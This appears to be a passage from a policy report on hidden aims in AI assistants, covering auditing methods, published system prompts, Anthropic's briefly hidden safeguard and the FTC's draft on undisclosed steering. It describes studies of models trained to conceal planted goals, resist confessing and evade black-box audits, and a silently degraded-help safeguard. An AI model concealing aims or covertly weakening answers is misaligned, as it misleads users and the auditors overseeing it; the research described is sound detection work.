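A positive score counts towards the suspected aim. One answer often tells the auditor little, so Amram adds up the scores of 30.

In one test, Amram gave Olmo 3, a small open model, a hidden prompt saying that it wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so and should act helpful. The model then answered everyday questions, such as what to do when a cashier hands over too much change. Amram removed any answer that gave the prompt away, and the rest looked like ordinary good advice. When the method compared 30 of these answers with 30 from the same model without the hidden prompt, it gave the higher score to the right batch 94% of the time. When Amram asked GPT-4.1 to tell the two apart, it was right 48% of the time, no better than chance.

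The auditor still has to guess the aim. When Amram described the target more vaguely, as an assistant with some hidden intention, the method also reacted to a model whose prompt only told it to love owls. The method was mostly detecting the presence of a system prompt, which nearly every commercial assistant has. With six possible prompts to choose from, it picked the right one 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

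This might be practical for the car site, since an auditor could go through a list of carmakers. But the experiments used small models, and deciding how high a score must be to count as suspicious requires running the audited model under each suspected prompt. A high score would be a reason to open an investigation and ask for the instructions, but it wouldn't show that anyone came to harm, since the model in this test gave good advice.

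### What auditors can find from the inside

An auditor who can read the car site's system prompt doesn't need a detector to find the hidden aim. Aims that come from training are harder to find because no single sentence states them.

Marks and colleagues (2025) made this problem into a game by training a model with a hidden aim and asking teams to find it. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the model had 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score answers during training. One was that reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. The model had then gone through further training to hide all this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim.

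The team that failed could only send the model questions and read its answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) attribute the difference in results to access to the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. One failed team is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), which studied models secretly loyal to a politician. Auditors who could only question the models found nothing unless they already knew whom the models favoured, while an AI monitor that read small samples of the training data flagged some of the bad examples.

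Companies also have earlier copies of their models, which outsiders usually lack. *Diff Mining* describes a way of finding the words that training has made unusually likely. For the model in the game, these words included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another planted belief.

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) planted hidden aims in two open models, including one to promote a fictional dessert brand. They then mapped the internal patterns shared by four other models and searched each altered model for patterns the map couldn't explain. The planted aim ranked first in all six runs, and suppressing its pattern stopped the behaviour. This is encouraging for anyone looking for a trained-in version of the Birch instruction, but both models were small. The aims were also narrow and added late, so they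 may leave clearer traces than a preference that develops gradually during training.

Tools that read a model's internals don't always detect hidden aims better than tools that use only its outputs. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as promoting themselves, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or trying to make users emotionally attached. They trained the models not to confess, then had an AI investigator try to identify each model's behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts by chatting alone and in 58% with its best tool, which had a second model write many different openings for the model being tested to continue as plain text. No tool that read the model's internals did as well overall. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate was only 22%, even though the investigator could make ten guesses and needed just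 one to be right.

Chatting worked well for finding flattery and self-promotion, which show up in ordinary conversations, so users have some chance of noticing them too. They are much less likely to notice a behaviour that appears only for certain people. One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this by chatting. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, which people can't do in a normal chat window. The model then produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and this exposed the behaviour.

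Detectors that use internal access can also generalise poorly. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on the internal workings of four open models. Detectors with access to even one internal layer did clearly better than those that saw only the text. But on kinds of lie they hadn't met in training, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers that learned about pizza and failed on plants had a similar problem.

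### Who should do the auditing

Srivastav and colleagues argue that bans on manipulative AI, including the EU's, assume that someone can detect the manipulation. They think such bans will be difficult to enforce, and they blame this on the unreliability of current detection methods rather than on the law.

They are right about a regulator that has only the answers. But fraud investigators usually look beyond the sales pitch. They demand documents and question employees, and sometimes an insider comes forward. One line of the car site's system prompt would be better evidence than 19,610 flagged answers. The argument is much stronger for slants that nobody chose, because no document records them.

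A company's own staff are best placed to look for hidden aims in its model, because they have its instructions, training data and earlier versions. They also have the most to lose from finding something. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) discuss recent incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in hacking. They argue that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to report them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them otherwise.

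Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want independent testing of the most advanced models before release. But the company being tested often decides how much the testers see. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that they had seven agreed questions, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything that wasn't public.

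Companies have real reasons to limit auditors' access, including protecting trade secrets and the privacy of people whose data they hold. Auditors could meet some of these concerns by working on the company's premises and keeping commercial details confidential. Letting the company choose the questions or edit the findings is harder to justify.

Even an auditor working inside a company could be shown a better-behaved version of the product than users get. Goyal and colleagues simulated a company that cheats by giving the auditor the model's answer to a different question. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at detecting this, however many questions they asked, while access to the model's internals exposed some of the cheating. The study used tiny classifiers rather than chatbots, but chatbot companies could try something similar. Researchers and journalists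 therefore remain useful as testers, because they use the same version as the public.

Detecting hidden aims requires independent auditors with a legal right to inside access, as well as outsiders who test the finished product. The auditors should also be independent of the government, or they could end up enforcing a slant, as China's regulator does.

How much access auditors need depends on whom they are auditing. A provider would have to give them access to its training data and earlier models, which is expensive and sensitive. A car site that rents its model from OpenAI has neither. Its auditor would mainly need the system prompt, any deals with carmakers, and a way to run the assistant with and without the line about the Birch.

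## Publishing the instructions given to AI systems

The car site could save an auditor some work by publishing its system prompt. Anyone could then read the line about the Birch, and the family might come across it before they bought a car. A few of the largest AI companies already publish some of the instructions they give their own chatbots.

### What the companies publish

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps. Willison notes that the company also keeps old versions online but doesn't publish the prompts for its programming tool, Claude Code, or for Claude Cowork.

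Old versions of the instructions show when a company changed its policy. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) points out that Anthropic at first let Claude write fiction with sexual or violent themes, within limits. Within months it had told Claude not to write graphic scenes at all.

A published prompt can also reveal how a company wants its AI to talk about the company. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks. Willison (2026) quotes the resulting instruction for Claude Opus 5 to confirm the suspension if asked and give "a fair, accurate account rather than sharing personal opinions". The instruction seems reasonable, and users can check its wording themselves.

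xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub in 2025. Neumann and colleagues used the dated edits to follow one week of changes that July. By the end of it, xAI had told Grok not to base its answers on "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". But the public record that month lacked at least one instruction that xAI was using.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The specification includes a "chain of command" for deciding whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a deployer and a user want different things. OpenAI has put the text in the public domain and released the prompts it used to test models against the specification. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced an update on 18 August that clarified how assistants should handle false premises and made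 "a few other small changes", which readers have to compare the versions to identify.

Anthropic's equivalent is a document called Claude's constitution. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a safety report released with the models, post-training aims to align the model's behaviour with the constitution's values. The constitution also sets some absolute limits, such as never helping anyone seize illegitimate control over society.

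| Document | What readers learn | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system prompts | Exact wording for Claude's website and mobile apps, with past versions | Claude Code, Cowork and other companies' products |
| xAI's system prompts | Wording for Grok, with dated edits | At least one live instruction in July 2025 |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | How models should behave and whose instructions come first | Deployers' prompts and the training data |
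| Anthropic's constitution | The values that training aims at | How well the training worked |
| Release notes | New models and the main changes | Details of smaller edits |

### What stays out of view

The most important omission for the family is the deployer's prompt. Anthropic could publish every word it writes for its own apps without revealing what a car site tells Claude to do. Neumann and colleagues report that some providers advise deployers to have their assistants "respectfully decline" to reveal the prompt.

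Most of these hidden prompts are probably routine. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) analysed 407 leaked or reconstructed prompts from 62 companies and found mainly operational instructions, with much less about values or refusals. But leaked prompts aren't a random sample, and a single line about the Birch would be easy to miss among pages of formatting rules. The nine official Anthropic prompts in the collection by Neumann and colleagues averaged nearly 12,000 characters.

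Companies reveal much less about training. Anthropic describes Fable 5's training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models. Anthropic also employs workers to choose between answers. Its short section on these workers covers fair pay and working conditions, but not what it tells them to prefer.

Prompts may also become less informative as models improve. The Decoder reports that Anthropic cut 80% of Claude Code's system prompt because its newest models work better with fewer instructions. If other companies do the same, training will account for more of a model's behaviour, so a published prompt will explain less of it.

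Publication is unsuitable for adjustments to individual users, since few people would want a chatbot's notes about them online. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe an alternative, a settings page where users can read, edit or delete anything Claude remembers about them. Claude leaves out topics such as health and beliefs unless the user chooses to include them.

### Do users want to see the instructions?

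Neumann, Pi and Singh surveyed 109 people, about nine in ten of whom used AI at least weekly. The researchers explained what system prompts are, showed real examples from Anthropic and xAI, and later asked whether people wanted transparency about the prompts. Of those surveyed, 67.9% definitely did, 21.1% said it depended on the situation, and 11% did not. The researchers combined the first two groups to reach their headline figure of 89% in favour of some transparency.

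People who said it depended often mentioned legal, medical or financial advice. Some wanted to see the instructions after the AI had refused an innocent request.

Many participants also accepted arguments against publishing prompts, with 72.5% agreeing that it could create security risks and 57% that people could misuse the information. Most still wanted transparency, but the question didn't involve giving anything up for it.

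The sample was small and unusually well informed, since only 12% had neither known nor suspected that such instructions existed. The researchers also asked about transparency after asking people to weigh the risks of system prompts, including bias, which may have increased the demand for disclosure. So the survey is decent evidence that regular users like the idea, but the 89% figure could be quite different among the general public.

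People who want to see a prompt may not read it. In the Michigan advertising experiment, only two people clicked on the label that would have shown them their own profile. When Neumann and colleagues asked what companies should disclose, 27% chose the full prompt, the most popular option, and 23% chose a summary. About 60% wanted the information when they first used a system and 55% when it changed.

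This suggests showing new users a short summary with a link to the full text, then telling them about important changes. The family would be much more likely to see the summary than a file on GitHub. The full text would still be useful to journalists and researchers, who could read it on everyone else's behalf.

### Do models follow their instructions?

A published instruction is a good guide to an assistant's behaviour only if the model follows it. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers from 2022 to 2025 that made claims about what system prompts and similar instructions can achieve.

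The papers often contradicted each other. Some found that stating values explicitly reduced unsafe answers, or that a deployer could change a model's behaviour without retraining it. Others found that models lost track of instructions in long conversations, obeyed some rules more than others, or behaved differently when the same instructions were reordered. Models sometimes followed a low-priority instruction more reliably than one that was supposed to override it.

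The review sorts claims and doesn't measure how large the effects were. Many of the papers also used models that are now old, so we can't use the review to estimate how often a current model ignores its prompt. Neumann and colleagues argue that better models won't remove what they call the "compliance illusion", in which a company can satisfy a regulator with well-written instructions while its AI does something else.

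Instructions can strongly affect a model's behaviour even when models don't follow them reliably. In the experiment with sponsored flights, a mild suggestion was enough to make most of the models favour an airline. A car site could therefore publish a sincere instruction to be impartial alongside a line about the Birch, and its model might reliably follow only the line about the Birch.

Anthropic found in testing that its new model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and reports that changes to the claude.ai prompt largely fixed the problem. But companies that build their own products on the model write their own prompts, so their users may not benefit.

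### What the US government asks of the AI it buys

In July 2025, the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truthfulness (which includes admitting uncertainty) and political neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

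The order is stricter about a hidden slant than an open one, which fits the argument from consent quite well. Vendors can show that they comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, test results or other documents.

The White House budget office explained the details in a memorandum that December. Neumann and colleagues found that the memorandum requires only fairly general documents, such as model cards, which usually leave out the system prompt. Agencies may ask for more, including instructions that another company added to the original provider's. But the memorandum doesn't clearly require anyone to test whether the instructions work. A vendor could hand over a prompt telling its model to be neutral even if the model's answers still favoured one side.

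The vendor makes these disclosures to the agency, so the public may never see them. The government also decides what counts as neutral, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogmas". The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation accept in their *Comments* (2026) that the order "may well be permissible" as a rule about government purchases, though they oppose extending it to the private market.

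A government can reasonably be choosy about what it buys. But a company might find it cheaper to give every customer the instructions it wrote for federal agencies. Neumann and colleagues warn that one country's requirements could spread to users elsewhere in this way. (Whether US law could force companies to publish their prompts comes up in the next section.)

### The case for secrecy

A good prompt can take months of trial and error to write, and a competitor could copy a published one in seconds. This is a serious worry for a small company whose product is largely a clever prompt running on somebody else's model, but it doesn't justify hiding every line. The instruction to encourage interest in the Birch, for example, contains no invention, and the site would hide it mainly because customers who saw it might discount the advice.

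Prompts can also contain technical details that would help an attacker, but a company could remove these before publishing the rest. Secrecy doesn't work very well either, because researchers have repeatedly extracted hidden prompts from many models. By July 2025, nearly 66,000 GitHub users had bookmarked the most popular collection of extracted prompts. Keeping a prompt secret may therefore hide it from ordinary users more than from determined attackers.

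Secrecy is easier to defend for safeguards that would weaken if people knew exactly how they worked. A spam filter would be much less useful if all its rules were public. Salvaggio accepts that OpenAI's hidden rewriting of image requests made its system harder to abuse, and that some of the changes were benign, such as replacing a living artist's name with a general description of their style. But the rewriting also stopped honest users and researchers from learning what biases the image model had.

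He recommends three rules that Gabriel Nicholas proposed for hidden moderation on social media. Companies should disclose what they do and when, use hidden methods sparingly, and give independent researchers data about those methods. These rules would let a company keep a list of blocked terms private while admitting that the list exists.

### Anthropic's invisible safeguard

In June 2026, Anthropic decided to make its model Fable 5 give worse answers to requests for help with building the most advanced language models, without telling the people who asked. It released the model on 9 June with a system card of more than 300 pages. If someone asked for risky help with biology or hacking, Fable 5 would instead openly hand the request to a weaker model.

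*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the original passage. According to that passage, the safeguards for these requests would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would keep answering but help less effectively. Some news reports described this as a silent switch to a weaker model, which the passage explicitly ruled out. Anthropic could reduce the model's helpfulness by modifying the prompt or altering the model's internal workings, so the system prompt on its website might not have revealed the change.

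Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. The company also said it worried about speeding up developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. It expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026).

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called it "shockingly hostile". Ready, who runs a small travel company, made the most practical objection, which was that a programmer who got a bad answer could not tell whether Claude had made a mistake, the problem had no solution, or Anthropic had deliberately weakened the help.

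Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Claude's apps now send flagged requests to a weaker model and notify the user. Anthropic removed the original description from the system card, but the card's list of changes shows that the company replaced an earlier version of the safeguard. According to another section, the earlier version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

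Anthropic explained why it had chosen an invisible safeguard in a post that frb reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time, whereas it could aim an invisible one more narrowly, release it sooner and make very few mistakes. The revised card says that Anthropic put coverage ahead of precision to launch quickly, so the visible version may well stop more innocent requests. But anyone it stops by mistake will know, and can complain or use another tool.

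Anthropic had disclosed the policy from the start, on page 13 of the card. Users could find out that the policy might weaken an answer, and why, but not whether it had weakened theirs. The disclosure was still valuable because it let critics object on the first day, without having to catch the model misbehaving.

When a company publishes a policy but hides each use of it, the secrecy is easier to accept if the influence serves the user, as with the assistant that steers a suicidal user towards help. Anthropic's safeguard worked against the user, who might have spent days following advice that the company had deliberately made worse. An open refusal would have withheld the help without misleading anyone.

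### What publication would tell the family

If the car site published the line about the Birch, the family would learn that something was influencing the answer and which car it favoured. They might not learn who benefited, because a prompt needn't record the reason for an instruction. The site could be earning a higher commission on the Birch, clearing old stock or doing the manufacturer a favour.

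The prompt would reveal even less about technique, and it wouldn't show how strongly the model followed the instruction. Oxford researchers had to run X's published template hundreds of times to find out how it affected answers about abortion.

That test does show how publication helps outsiders. Once the car site's prompt was public, a consumer group could run the same model with and without the line about the Birch and compare the answers. The group couldn't tell from outside whether the site was using the published prompt, but an auditor with access to the site's systems could check.

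Neumann and colleagues recommend keeping a record of every version of a prompt, and testing the provider's and deployer's instructions together, since the two can interact. They contrast this with the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which providers of the most advanced models give evaluators the system prompt in confidence. This is a sensible compromise when there are good reasons not to publish the prompt. But the code doesn't require a change log or a new evaluation when the prompt changes, so an evaluation could be out of date within a day.

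The companies do some testing of their own. OpenAI has released its test prompts, so outsiders can repeat part of its work. Anthropic measures how well its models follow the constitution, but Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations reported in the system card. Outside checks matter most where the company would profit from the bad behaviour being tested for, as the car site would if its assistant pushed the Birch harder than the published line suggested.

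The car site could give the family a fair chance without publishing its whole prompt. It could show them any instruction that favours a particular car, in the exact words the model receives, and explain why it's there. It could keep the rest private, provided an independent auditor could read it and check that nothing in it promotes a car.

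## The US proposal to treat undisclosed steering as deception

Companies that publish their AI's instructions mostly do so by choice. On 1 July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy that would put legal pressure on the others. Under the draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company that steers its AI towards an aim users wouldn't expect, without telling them, is probably deceiving them. Section 5 of the FTC Act already forbids such deception. The draft drew strong objections, including from groups that have often urged the FTC to pursue technology companies for deception.

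### How the argument works

The FTC has used the same basic test since 1983. A company deceives consumers if:

1. it says something, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead them;
2. they are acting reasonably in the circumstances;
3. the matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

The FTC doesn't have to show that the company misled any particular person, as the media-policy group Free Press (2026) notes. This makes the test useful against hidden influence, whose effect on any one person is hard to prove.

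To apply the test to AI, the FTC first quotes advertising slogans from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, such as "Like an expert in your pocket". It concludes that the companies have led people to believe their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. Users therefore expect an AI to pursue the goal they give it and to be as accurate as it can. The FTC adds that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time, a figure from a *Forbes* column about Anthropic's research.

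If the company then steers answers towards a different goal without saying so, users don't get what its advertising led them to expect. Steptoe, a law firm, quotes the FTC's example of a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". The FTC also doesn't accept public pressure, a company's own policy preferences or a state law as an excuse for undisclosed steering.

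The FTC's proposal does not treat unintended errors as deception. A model that invents a court case because of its technical limits may be a bad product, but nobody designed it to mislead. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) calls this distinction sensible and wants the FTC to expand it. Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, criticises much of the rest of the draft.

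A company may still give its AI other aims if it discloses them clearly. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, the FTC says that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service isn't enough, and that one shown once and then left in fine print probably isn't either. The further the AI departs from what users would expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. The FTC already takes a similar approach to disguised advertising.

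The FTC's examples are political, but its reasoning would also cover commercial aims. Suppose a company advertises a general-purpose assistant as an impartial expert while telling it to encourage interest in the Birch. The company gave the instruction deliberately, users wouldn't expect it, and it could easily affect which car they buy.

Anthropic's invisible safeguard of June 2026 might also have broken the disclosure rule, because the company disclosed it in a technical document that most customers would never open.

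### Why the FTC named Colorado

The FTC wrote the draft because Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directed it to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The order gave the FTC 90 days, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), so the draft came nearly four months late. The commissioners voted 2–0 to release it.

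The order singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which banned "algorithmic discrimination". The FTC worries that a company could try to comply with such a law by distorting accurate outputs to even out results between groups, while still advertising its system as accurate.

Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the original rules when the FTC published its draft. xAI had sued the state in April, the Justice Department had joined the case, and a federal court had temporarily barred the state from enforcing the law. In May, the legislature passed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FTC acknowledges in a footnote that Colorado "materially revised" the law but maintains that the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

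The new version does not seem to raise those concerns for chatbots. According to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation), it covers systems that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care, and excludes systems not intended for such uses. Developers must supply documentation, and companies that use the systems must notify the people affected. These provisions do not specify how an assistant should answer a question about history or compare two cars.

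The FTC also treats efforts to reduce bias as a threat to accuracy. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects this, and the ACLU (2026) gives a counterexample. A LinkedIn algorithm promoted men over women because men hunted for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting that bias would have made the recommendations more accurate. In other cases, a lender might even out results by ignoring information that does predict repayment. The FTC's theory could apply there, but only if the lender misled people about what it was doing.

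The claim that federal law overrides Colorado's looks weak. Sayyed points out that a company could adjust its system to satisfy Colorado and tell users it had done so. The FTC's rule on disclosure would then protect the company, so it could obey both governments.

The draft also lacks the force of law. A policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency issues, as the law firm BCLP (2026) explains. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to enforce a policy statement about the internet against Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the commission's order in 2010 because the agency hadn't based the order on a duty that Congress had given it.

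Public comments closed on 31 July, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. The draft alone might change what companies do, because an FTC investigation is expensive even for a company that would win in court.

### No model has an unaltered baseline

To accuse a company of steering its model away from accuracy, the FTC seems to need some idea of how the model would have answered without the steering. Critics reply that no unsteered version exists. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build these systems. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF explain the problem in more detail.

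In the strictest technical sense, a model trained only on raw text is accurate when its output matches the probabilities in that text, whether or not the text was true. Such a model may ramble on instead of stopping. Post-training makes it useful, but people have to decide which answers are better. Even raters who were a perfect cross-section of society would pass on their society's assumptions. So the company has no earlier, purely factual version of its assistant to go back to.

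The three groups also doubt that "accurate" can describe a chatbot's behaviour as a whole. A program that diagnoses a disease can be right or wrong about a patient, whereas a chatbot selects one answer from an enormous number of possible ones, much as a search engine ranks its results. Individual facts in the answer can be wrong, but all eight figures in the Birch answer were right.

They are correct about how models work. The tests of AI rewriting tools support them, since models from several companies favoured gun control without being instructed to. A regulator that ordered those companies to make their models neutral would first have to decide what counts as a neutral position on gun control.

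But a regulator doesn't need to know what a perfectly neutral comparison would look like to judge whether a company hid an aim that conflicts with the user's. The family asked which car suited them, while the car site's system prompt shows that the site chose to promote the Birch. Its web pages show whether it told anyone. Similarly, a financial adviser who secretly takes a commission for recommending a fund has deceived the client, even though nobody can define ideal financial advice.

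Several critics accept much of this reply. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say that ordinary deception law may apply when a company secretly designs its product to work differently from how it describes it. The ACLU wants the FTC to keep pursuing false claims about AI products. Sayyed agrees with the FTC that a company's motive is no defence, and he says the deception lies in the mismatch between what a company tells people and what it does. He wants the FTC to limit itself to things it can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources the company named.

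The reply is most convincing when there is a written instruction and the user has a definite goal. In February 2025, Grok had an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk spread misinformation. This is as clear a case as the Birch, because the instruction defeated the purpose of anyone who asked Grok who spread misinformation.

It works less well when many different answers would satisfy the user. Someone who wants advice about a marriage, or an explanation of the abortion debate, has no single goal that an instruction plainly defeats. X's template for Grok included an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. A regulator who said this worked against users would probably be relying on a view of what counts as a fair explanation of abortion, which brings back the baseline problem.

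The reply doesn't cover slants that nobody chose, such as the models' preference for Hyundai, unless a company found the slant and kept it for profit. Proving that would require the company's internal documents.

Post-training is harder to judge than a single instruction because it involves too many choices for a company to warn users about them all. The FTC accepts that AI systems usually pursue several aims at once and that users often expect this, and it admits that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". One workable test is whether users would object if they found out. Few people would mind that a company's raters preferred polite answers, but many would mind if the company had told those raters to mark down any answer that recommended a competitor.

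Finally, showing that a company hid an aim doesn't show how much the aim changed the answers. Comparing the model's answers with and without the instruction would show how much the instruction changed them, even though the version without it also has biases.

### What users expect

The FTC has little evidence about what users expect, even though its theory depends on those expectations. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the agency cites no survey, study or complaint data, although it requires companies to have evidence for their claims. The figure on fact-checking doesn't supply the missing evidence. As Sayyed says, it shows that people rely on AI answers, but they could do so while expecting companies to balance accuracy against safety, the law and tone.

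Sayyed also thinks the FTC takes advertising slogans too literally. The law allows for "puffery", meaning exaggeration that ordinary people don't take seriously, and "Meet your thinking partner" makes no promise that anyone could check. The FTC has also combined different companies' slogans into one promise. xAI advertised Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", while Anthropic advertised Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". Anyone who chose Claude because of that slogan had some warning that Anthropic cared about more than accuracy.

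The ACLU's evidence about expectations isn't strong either. The ACLU argues that people may well expect AI tools to obey discrimination laws, and cites a survey in which 91% of UK adults said companies should develop and use AI in ways that treat people fairly. The survey result measures what people want from AI, not whether they think the tools they use are fair.

The FTC could find out by ordering companies to hand over information. Sayyed suggests using this power to learn what companies promise, what consumers expect and whether hidden steering happens. Researchers could also show people a company's advertisements and ask what they would expect from its chatbot. Probably few people would expect an assistant sold as impartial to have instructions to promote one car. Expectations about how a chatbot handles politics probably vary much more.

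Sayyed also objects that the FTC is normally cautious about intervening when a product is cheap and people use it often and can easily judge it, because a seller who deceives them will lose their business. Many chatbots are cheap and people use them daily, but users often can't easily tell whether a chatbot has a hidden aim. The family could drive the Birch for years without learning why the assistant recommended it.

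### Whose aims count as ideological

The FTC's examples of hidden aims include "equity", the correction of historical injustices and "left-wing ideology". Sayyed notes that they all lean the same way politically. He also objects that the FTC exempts some refusals and limits imposed for cybersecurity without explaining why they aren't deceptive. Undisclosed safety limits, like undisclosed political aims, can frustrate a user's request. Most users probably expect an AI to refuse to help with hacking, which would justify the exemption, but the FTC needs evidence for that too.

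Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the changes to Grok's instructions are exactly what the draft describes, but say the Trump administration has taken no action against Grok's developer, xAI. The Defense Department awarded xAI a $200 million contract shortly after Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Trump has meanwhile called Anthropic "woke" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Companies have good reason to fear that the FTC will apply the principle selectively, though that doesn't make the principle wrong.

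Sayyed would reword the policy to cover any undisclosed aim, whatever its politics, if there is evidence that users expected something else and the difference matters to them. This would be a clear improvement and would fit the arguments about consent and defence, since users can't consent to a hidden aim, whether it is conservative or progressive.

Neutral wording wouldn't settle who decides what is accurate, though. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF use the example of vaccines. A World Health Organization (WHO) committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines don't cause autism. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now rejects that conclusion, saying it isn't based on evidence. If the FTC sided with the CDC, it could accuse a company that trained its model to give the WHO's answer of steering the model away from the truth.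 A future commission could make the same accusation against a company whose model gave the CDC's answer.

The FTC could avoid many of these disputes by looking only for hidden aims that conflict with users' goals. For example, it could show that a company had secretly sold a drug maker favourable answers without ruling on whether the drug worked. The FTC would also have less power to punish answers that the president disliked.

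### What the government can make companies disclose

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media platforms express themselves when they choose which posts to display and how, and that the government may not try to "un-bias" private speech. The ACLU argues that developers make similar choices when they decide what their models should write, as OpenAI does with its rule against erotica and gore. Sayyed is more cautious, because the Court didn't decide how this applies to AI and Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the question in a separate opinion.

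Even the ACLU doesn't think the First Amendment protects every use of AI. It distinguishes speech from conduct, such as using software to reject job applicants, which governments can regulate.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF ask what people would think if an agency told newspapers with an undisclosed ideology to change their editing or print a permanent disclaimer. The comparison is persuasive when the slant is political, but it helps the car site less because the FTC already stops newspapers from disguising advertisements as journalism.

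Under the draft, if the FTC considered a company's aim ideological, the company would have to drop the aim, disclose it prominently or risk a lawsuit. The draft wouldn't directly order anyone to publish a disclaimer, but the three groups say these options amount to forcing companies to profess a belief, because a company would have to announce that it had put ideology above accuracy.

Governments have more freedom to require factual disclosures in commercial speech. The leading case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require that information because it was "purely factual and uncontroversial", concerned the terms of his own services and helped to prevent deception. A disclosure rule also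 mustn't be unjustified or too burdensome.

Later cases show the limits of this permission. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres opposed to abortion tell visitors about abortions available through the state. The notice described services the centres did not provide, and abortion is a controversial subject. In 2024, a federal appeals court objected to another California law, which required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech. It held that the law forced them to give their policy views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

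A notice reading "We have told this assistant to encourage interest in the Birch" would probably be safe under these cases, because it states a plain fact about the site's own product. A notice reading "This assistant puts ideology before accuracy" probably would not be, because the company might sincerely reject that description. Sayyed suggests that the FTC promise to accept any accurate, factual account of a system's aims and limits, written in the company's own words.

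Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest three duties that might survive a challenge. One is to publish model cards, short documents that describe a model in a standard way, like a nutrition label.

| What companies would publish | Why the duty might survive | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | They contain technical facts, and many companies already publish them | Companies don't agree on what to include |
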